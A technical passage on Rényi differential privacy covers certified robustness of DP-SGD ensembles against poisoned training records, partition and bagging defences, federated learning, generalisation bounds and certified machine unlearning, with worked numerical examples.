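The theorem assumes that all r records together move the sum by at most one clipping norm. DP-SGD doesn't satisfy this assumption, because it clips each gradient separately and two altered records in the same batch can move the sum by 2C. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* points out the error and uses the correct pair of distributions. For r added records, the centre of the noisy sum moves by i with probability C(r, i) · q^i · (1 − q)^{r−i}, so the one-record mixture becomes

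Σ_i C(r, i) · q^i · (1 − q)^{r−i} · N(i, σ²).

At order 2, the Rényi divergence between this mixture and N(0, σ²) is the logarithm of the average of e^{ij/σ²}, where i and j are independent draws of the number of altered records in a batch. For 80 altered records, σ = 3 and q ≈ 0.0021, the correction raises the divergence by about a fifth and reduces a claimed radius of 80 to about 73. The error is modest because a batch seldom contains two altered records. It can be far larger when there is little noise. At σ = 0.2, which one published comparison uses, a second altered record in a batch increases the shift from 5 to 10 standard deviations of the noise.

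### From noise level to certified radius

Suppose a designer trains 1,000 networks on MNIST with σ = 3 and batches of 128 for 10 passes through the data. Each run takes about 4,688 steps and behaves roughly like a single Gaussian step with noise σ/(q√T) ≈ 20.5 clipping norms. For one test digit, 950 of the networks predict "7". At 99.9% confidence, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit for p1 is 0.925, so no other label has a probability above 0.075.

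At r = 18, each batch has a 3.8% chance of containing an altered record, and the Rényi divergence over the whole run is about 0.82 at order 2. The lower bound on the probability of "7" is tightest near order 1.4, where it is 0.43. The upper bound on any other label is tightest near order 2.5, where it is 0.39, so the prediction is safe. At r = 19, the lower bound falls to 0.40 and the upper bound rises to 0.42, so the certificate covers only 18 added or removed records, or 9 replacements.

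Other ways of turning the same training run into a certificate give very different answers.

| Method | Records certified |
| --- | --- |
| One (ε, δ) pair with δ = 0.00001, generic group privacy, PixelDP's condition | 5 |
| Rényi curve for one record, Mironov's group rule | 8 |
| Rényi curve for r records, condition of Liu and colleagues | 18 |
| Rényi curve for r records, condition of Li and colleagues | 23 |
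| Gaussian approximation of the whole run, exact condition | 28 |

Most of the gain comes from computing the curve for r records directly. The uncorrected formula with q′ gives 19 instead of 18. The condition that Li and colleagues devised for noisy images also applies here and adds 5 records. The last row is an approximation, which *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* turns into a proof by composing privacy profiles numerically.

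The certified number grows roughly in proportion to

σ · √(n/(B·E)),

where n is the size of the dataset, B the batch size and E the number of epochs. Doubling the noise doubles the radius if the votes stay the same. Training for one epoch instead of ten would raise it to nearly 60. A dataset 100 times as large allows ten times as many altered records, which is a tenth of the previous share. Eighteen records are already only 0.03% of MNIST.

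### Results on three image datasets

Liu and colleagues trained 1,000 small networks on each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. For CIFAR-10 they trained 500 networks on random subsets of 10,000 photographs, which takes less time. They tried a simple network and the larger ResNet-18. All certificates have an error probability of 0.1%, and the radius counts additions and removals.

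On Fashion-MNIST, the voting method correctly classified and certified 52.2% of the test images at a radius of 80, while no rival method exceeded 27.2%. Its median radius was 56% larger than that of bagging, one of the rivals, and its maximum was 130% larger. On CIFAR-10, the method that averages scores roughly doubled the largest radius of the earlier defences. Rényi bounds also certified more than (ε, δ)-DP bounds on the same networks.

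The sensitivity error affects all of the Rényi figures. For the Fashion-MNIST comparison, which used σ = 3 and batches of 128, the radius of 80 should be about 73. This correction probably preserves much of the 25-point lead. The CIFAR-10 comparison with ResNet-18 is less reliable because it used σ = 0.2.

More noise increased the largest radii and lowered accuracy on clean data, as it does for smoothed images. The designer must search for a good combination of noise, sampling rate and clipping norm, and Liu and colleagues tuned the clipping norm for each experiment. The certificate treats these settings as fixed, so a strict guarantee requires choosing them without looking at the possibly poisoned training data.

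### Ensembles trained on parts of the data

Other certified defences limit the attacker by showing each network only part of the data. Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) uses a fixed rule to assign each record to one of N separate parts, trains one network on each part and takes a majority vote. An added or removed record affects only one part, so it can move at most one vote from the leading label to the runner-up. If the leading label has n1 votes and the runner-up has n2, then r added or removed records cannot change the prediction as long as r is less than (n1 − n2)/2.

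The proof uses no noise or sampling, and its certificate holds with certainty. If 95 of 100 networks label a digit "7" and the other 5 agree on another label, DPA certifies the prediction against 44 changes, compared with 18 in the DP-SGD example with a similar majority. Getting 95 votes is difficult because, with 100 parts, each network trains on only 600 of the 60,000 digits, or 500 of the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10. A radius of 80 requires at least 161 parts, even if the vote is unanimous.

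Bagging, which Jia, Cao and Gong analysed, trains each network on a random sample instead. If an attacker replaces 80 of 60,000 digits and each network trains on 100 drawn at random, a network has a 12.5% chance of seeing at least one replaced digit. The attack can therefore change any label's probability by at most 12.5 percentage points. A larger sample makes the network more accurate but also more likely to include a replaced digit.

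DP-SGD lets every network learn from the full dataset but adds noise to each step. Which approach works better depends on how well the network learns from little data compared with how well it tolerates noise. Liu and colleagues gave all the methods the same architecture and chose the bagging sample size so that both methods had the same accuracy without an attack. They note that this changed the relative performance of DPA and bagging from the original papers. The large lead on Fashion-MNIST may therefore not carry over to architectures that suit the older methods better. DPA's need for deterministic training, which they also criticize, is a smaller obstacle because a designer can usually fix the random seed.

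Rényi bounds can't describe Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA). If we treat DPA as a mechanism that returns one of the N parts of the training data at random, an attack that alters a part adds an output that was impossible before. The Rényi divergence is therefore infinite, as it is for uniform noise on an image. The total variation distance is only r/N when r parts are altered, and it recovers the voting certificate.

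### The cost of many trained networks

The vote needs many independently trained networks, and the designer must keep them all to make predictions. The number of networks also limits the radius. In the MNIST example, a unanimous vote for "7" would certify the prediction against 19 changes with 100 networks and 30 changes with 1,000. Training can run in parallel, but Liu and colleagues expect the expense to restrict the method to systems where attacks are a particular concern. The method can't certify individual predictions if a model is so large that its owner can afford to train it only once. The owner could still use a bound on average damage like that of Ma and colleagues.

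### Federated learning

In federated learning, many users train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the users, who train it on their own data and return the changes for the server to average. A malicious user can alter his data or send back harmful changes. Partitioning doesn't limit his influence to one part of the system, because his changes enter the shared model that other users train in the next round.

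Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, studied two kinds of guarantee. For user-level privacy, adjacent inputs differ in all of one user's data. The server clips each user's whole update to a fixed maximum length, adds up the updates and adds Gaussian noise. This is DP-SGD with users in place of records, and the guarantee covers anything a malicious user sends. For record-level privacy, adjacent inputs differ in one training example, and the users add noise during their own training. This guarantee suits a few hospitals that trust one another but may hold some corrupted records, though it doesn't cover a hospital that ignores the protocol.

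The researchers used a Rényi accountant to add up the rounds, and they expressed their main certificates through the resulting (ε, δ) pair. Generic group privacy extends the pair to k users, and PixelDP's condition then simplifies to

k < (1/(2ε)) · log((p1 + d)/(p2 + d)), where d = δ/(e^ε − 1).

With ε = 0.5, a negligible δ, p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.1, the prediction is safe against 2 malicious users. The first row of the MNIST table uses the same formula, and the third row shows how much a designer could gain by keeping the Rényi curve and computing it for k users directly.

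In tests on images and tweets, Xie and colleagues found that stronger privacy certified more predictions up to a point, then fewer, probably because the model became too inaccurate. To see this trade-off in the formula, suppose ε = 1 gives p1 = 0.95 and p2 = 0.03, which certifies the prediction against 1 malicious user. If ε = 0.3 lowers p1 to 0.85 and raises p2 to 0.10, the number increases to 3. If ε = 0.1 gives p1 = 0.40 and p2 = 0.35, it falls to 0, because the noise has removed most of p1's lead over p2.

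By contrast, more privacy always strengthened the guarantee on average damage. As in the work of Ma and colleagues, this guarantee limits how far an attacker can reduce his cost below its level on clean data. The lower bound on that cost was generally close to the measured value when few users or records were malicious or the attack was strong.

Two models with the same ε could have different certificates, depending on whether training clipped each layer of the network separately or the whole update at once. When users' data differed more from one another, the model became less accurate and its predictions tolerated fewer attackers.

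## Guarantees for redrawn samples and deleted records

Training data can change without an attacker. The designer might have drawn a different sample from the same population, or a person might ask the designer to delete their record. A Rényi bound on the training algorithm helps in both cases because it limits how much the model depends on any one record.

### Training loss and fresh data

A model usually does better on its training records than on fresh ones, and the difference in average loss is called the generalisation gap. If replacing one training record hardly changes the model, the model cannot have fitted that record much better than a fresh one.

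An algorithm satisfies ρ-zCDP if replacing one record keeps its Rényi curve at or below ρα. Bun and Steinke show that when such an algorithm is trained on n independent records, the mutual information between the training set and the model is at most ρn. Mutual information here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if the model came from a separate sample. The bound follows from considering the records one at a time. Given the earlier records, replacing the next one changes the model's distribution by a divergence of at most ρ, and averaging over the later records cannot increase this. Each of the n records therefore adds at most ρ to the mutual information.

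Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, turned mutual information into a bound on the expected gap. If the model were independent of the data, its average loss on n records would stray from its true mean no more than a Gaussian with standard deviation s/√n, where s = 1/2 for losses between 0 and 1. A standard inequality for the Kullback–Leibler divergence then gives, for every λ > 0,

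λ · gap ≤ I + λ²s²/(2n).

The best λ is √(2nI)/s, which yields

gap ≤ √(2s²I/n).

With I ≤ ρn and s = 1/2, the gap is at most √(ρ/2), which does not depend on n. For ρ = 0.01 this is about 0.07, so a classifier with a training error of 5% has an expected error of at most about 12% on fresh data.

A shorter argument gives the same figure for bounded losses. Replacing a training record with a fresh one makes the original a record that the model was not trained on. The replacement changes the model's distribution by at most √(ρ/2) in total variation distance, so the expected loss on the original record changes by at most that much. The mutual information argument also covers unbounded losses whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

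The bound on the gap depends on which units are independent. If a photographer contributes bursts of five nearly identical pictures, the independent units are the bursts. Replacing a whole burst can multiply the divergence by 25, which raises the bound from 0.07 to 0.35. For records with arbitrary dependence, Bun and Steinke prove only I ≤ ρn².

*Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) bounds the error using the mutual information between the model and each record, instead of between the model and the whole dataset. Under zCDP the worst case is still √(ρ/2), but the bound is smaller when most records influence the model less than the privacy guarantee allows.

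### Guarantees for a single training run

An expected gap of 0.07 is compatible with a gap of 1 in 7% of training runs and none in the rest. A designer who trains once needs a bound that holds with high probability. Mutual information is poor at this. To keep the gap below a with failure probability β, Xu and Raginsky need

n = (8s²/a²) · (I/β + log(2/β)),

which grows in proportion to 1/β.

Orders above 1 remove this problem. Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage*, use Sibson's mutual information I_α, which replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a Rényi divergence of order α. (It also chooses the comparison distribution for the model that makes the divergence smallest.) Their proof uses Hölder's inequality, like Mironov's probability preservation. Let A be the event that the gap exceeds a. For a model independent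 of the data, Hoeffding's inequality gives A a probability of at most 2e^{−na²/(2s²)}. For the real model, the probability is then at most

(e^{I_α} · 2e^{−na²/(2s²)})^{(α−1)/α}.

The required sample size now grows only with log(1/β). Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, a = 0.1, and both kinds of information equal 5.

| Failure probability β | Records needed, mutual information | Records needed, order 2 |
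| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | about 101,000 | about 750 |
| 0.0001 | about 10 million | about 1,200 |

As α falls to 1, the exponent (α − 1)/α falls to 0 and the bound becomes trivial.

It is hard to show that I_α is small. Comparing every dataset with one fixed dataset and applying Bun and Steinke's group bound to all n records gives I_α ≤ n²ρα. With 60,000 records, a = 0.1 and α = 2, this bound is useful only if ρ is below about 0.0000002, which would require an enormous amount of noise. This simple argument does not use the fact that the records are independent. Xu and Raginsky cite other work that derives high-probability bounds for bounded losses directly from differential privacy.

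### Are the bounds useful at practical noise levels?

The table shows the largest ρ that yields a given ε at δ = 0.00001 under Mironov's conversion, and the resulting bound on the expected gap for losses between 0 and 1.

| ε | ρ | Bound on the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.72 |

The bound is almost uninformative at ε = 8. At ε = 1 it is valid but weak compared with testing on 10,000 fresh records, which measures the true error to within 0.014 with 95% confidence.

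The actual divergence of a training run can give a tighter bound on the expected gap than its quoted ε. In the MNIST example with σ = 3 and ten passes through the data, replacing one digit changes the model's distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.0048, so the expected gap is at most 0.05. If the batch size, noise and number of passes stay fixed, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

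The bounds are more useful when no fresh data are available. If an analyst tests a thousand models on the same test set and chooses each based on earlier scores, the last models may fit it by chance. Adding noise to the scores limits this effect. If all the published scores together satisfy ρ-zCDP with respect to the test records, the expected gap for the final model is again at most √(ρ/2).

### Rényi unlearning

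Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data erased. Deleting a record from the database does not remove its influence on a trained model, and retraining without it after every request takes a lot of computation. Machine unlearning is meant to produce nearly the same result as retraining while using less.

*Langevin Unlearning* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines (α, ε)-Rényi unlearning as a property of a training algorithm and an unlearning procedure together. They satisfy it if the Rényi divergence of order α between the updated model and a model retrained on the dataset after the deletion is at most ε in both directions. In this definition, a deletion replaces the record with an arbitrary one, so the dataset keeps its size.

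Differential privacy is a stronger requirement than unlearning, because the original model must be nearly independent of every record before anyone asks for a deletion. Unlearning responds to a known request, and the designer can change the model before releasing it again. *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (2025) points out that a differentially private training algorithm already satisfies certified unlearning, because the original model is close enough to the retrained one. Unlearning is useful when the designer wants less noise during training than privacy would require.

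*The Unseen Threat* (2026) examines how a model can still show knowledge of deleted records when queried on slightly perturbed copies of them. Such queries are post-processing, so a Rényi certificate limits what they can reveal, but if ε is large, the model's answers could still differ noticeably from the retrained model's.

### How noisy gradient descent forgets

Chien and colleagues train by noisy gradient descent on the whole dataset. When a request arrives, they continue for K steps on the new dataset:

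y_{k+1} = Π(y_k − η∇f_{D′}(y_k) + √(2ησ²) · W_k).

Here η is the step size, W_k is standard Gaussian noise, and Π moves the weights back into a ball of fixed radius if they leave it.

A model with one weight shows why this works. Suppose the loss is a parabola with curvature m. The weight of the old model and that of a model already trained on D′ then have Gaussian distributions with the same width but different centres. Each gradient step multiplies both the widths and the gap between the centres by c = 1 − ηm, which by itself leaves the divergence unchanged. The fresh noise then restores the widths but not the gap, so each full step multiplies the divergence by c². With ηm = 0.1, c² is 0.81, and 22 steps reduce the divergence by 99%.

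The general theorem says that K steps reduce an initial divergence ε_0 to at most

ε_0 · exp(−(R_1 + … + R_K)/α),

where each R_k > 0 depends on the loss. The best rate is for strongly convex losses, whose curvature is at least m everywhere. The gradient must also change smoothly, and each record's gradient must have a length of at most M, which clipping can ensure. In the one-weight example the theorem gives R_k = 0.19. At order 2 it needs 49 steps for the same 99% reduction, and at order 10 it needs 243, although the true number is 22 at every order.

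The starting divergence is small for large datasets. For S deleted records and a strongly convex loss, it is at most

ε_0 = 4αS²M²/(mσ²n²).

With α = 2, M = 1, m = 0.01, σ = 0.03 and n = 10,000, one deletion gives 0.009, so a target of 0.1 requires no extra steps. Deleting 100 records at once gives 89, which takes 72 steps to fall to 0.1 at the rate above. Retraining usually starts from a distribution whose distance from the target does not shrink as n grows, so the saving over retraining is greatest for large datasets.

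Requests that arrive one after another are harder to account for, because the old model is then only approximately the one that training on the previous dataset would have produced. Chien and colleagues combine this error with the error from the new request, using the weak triangle inequality that Mironov used for groups, which requires bounds at twice the order for each new request. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) also covers sequences of deletions and uses the same contraction factor, 1 − ηm, for strongly convex losses. In its analysis, enough noise during training can make extra noise unnecessary for the first deletion.

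### Savings over retraining

Chien and colleagues tested logistic regression on telling the digits 3 and 8 apart in MNIST and on classifying CIFAR-10 photographs from features precomputed by a public network. After converting to (ε, δ) with δ = 1/n, they found that one step was enough to delete one record at every ε they tried between 0.1 and 5. Accuracy was similar to that of retraining, which took 10,000 steps.

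Deleting 100 records at once with ε = 1 took up to about 2,500 steps. At σ = 0.05, the original model had an ε of about 100, which gives almost no privacy, and unlearning still brought it down to 1. An earlier method, Descent-to-Delete, adds noise only once, to the final weights. Langevin unlearning needed 40% fewer steps than Descent-to-Delete when handling requests in batches of 20, but it could need more with batches of 5 because of the weak triangle inequality.

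The comparison with retraining depends on the starting point. The researchers drew the initial weights from a Gaussian centred at 1,000, far from a good solution, and fixed the 10,000 steps in advance to make sure every method converged. Retraining from a better starting point would probably take fewer steps.

Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, reduce the noise by adjusting it to the record being deleted. They add up the lengths of the record's gradients during training, each multiplied by the step size, and give less weight to early steps because later contraction shrinks their effect. A record that the model fitted well throughout training has short gradients, so deleting it takes little noise.

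They compare the updated model with one that went through the same training and unlearning steps without the deleted record, rather than with a model simply retrained without it. This lets the designer train without noise and add it only when somebody requests a deletion. Under the definition of Chien and colleagues, noiseless retraining would produce a single fixed model, and its divergence from any noisy model would be infinite.

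Benarroch and colleagues tested the noisy-training version on ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, using it to estimate depth in photographs of rooms. Training took 800 steps and unlearning 80. Across 38,400 image patches, the median patch needed one-eleventh of the noise that a uniform guarantee for all patches would require. At ε = 0.1, the test error after deletion was between 0.8 and 3.0 metres for most of the five patches they examined closely, compared with 5.4 metres for Langevin unlearning.

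Part of this gain comes from replacing Rényi accounting with Gaussian differential privacy, which converts exactly to (ε, δ). With the same uniform sensitivity bound for every patch, the new accounting and separate noise levels for training and unlearning reduced the error from 5.4 to 4.5 metres at ε = 0.1. From about ε = 0.5 upwards, the two methods gave nearly the same error. Anyone who learns the individual noise level also learns something about the deleted record. The main certificate leaves out this privacy loss, which the researchers calculate separately.

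### Without convexity

The loss of a deep network has many separate valleys. Two copies of the network may settle in different valleys, and a gradient step can then push the copies further apart. They become indistinguishable only after the noise has had time to carry each copy over the ridges between valleys.

The theorem of Chien and colleagues still guarantees exponential decay, but the rate can be extremely small. With a step size of 0.01, σ = 1, M = 1 and weights confined to a ball of radius 1, its worst-case rate reduces the divergence by less than one part in 10^90 per step. The researchers acknowledge that the bound is too loose for practical use, and they tested only convex losses.

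*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) avoids the problem by clipping. The procedure first moves the trained weights into a ball of radius C, so any two models are at most 2C apart. It then fine-tunes on the remaining data with clipped gradients, so each step can add only a limited distance. The noise at each step masks part of the total distance. Masking a distance a_t with noise of standard deviation σ_t adds αa_t²/(2σ_t²) to the Rényi bound of order α. Once the noise has masked the whole distance, the sum of these terms is the certificate, whatever the shape of the loss.

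This can need a lot of noise. Even if the gradients add no distance, covering 2C in 100 steps with a divergence of 1 at order 2 requires σ_t = 0.2C on every weight. In a network with ten million weights, the noise vector at each step is about 630 times the maximum length of the original weight vector. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) keeps a Rényi guarantee but adds the noise to one block of weights at a time, which limits the disruption at each stage.

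*SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning, describes non-convexity as a key barrier to certified unlearning in modern deep networks. For now, a designer can avoid this barrier by keeping a pretrained network fixed and training only a linear final layer, as in the depth experiment. The certificate then covers only the final layer, so the fixed network must have been trained without the deleted record.
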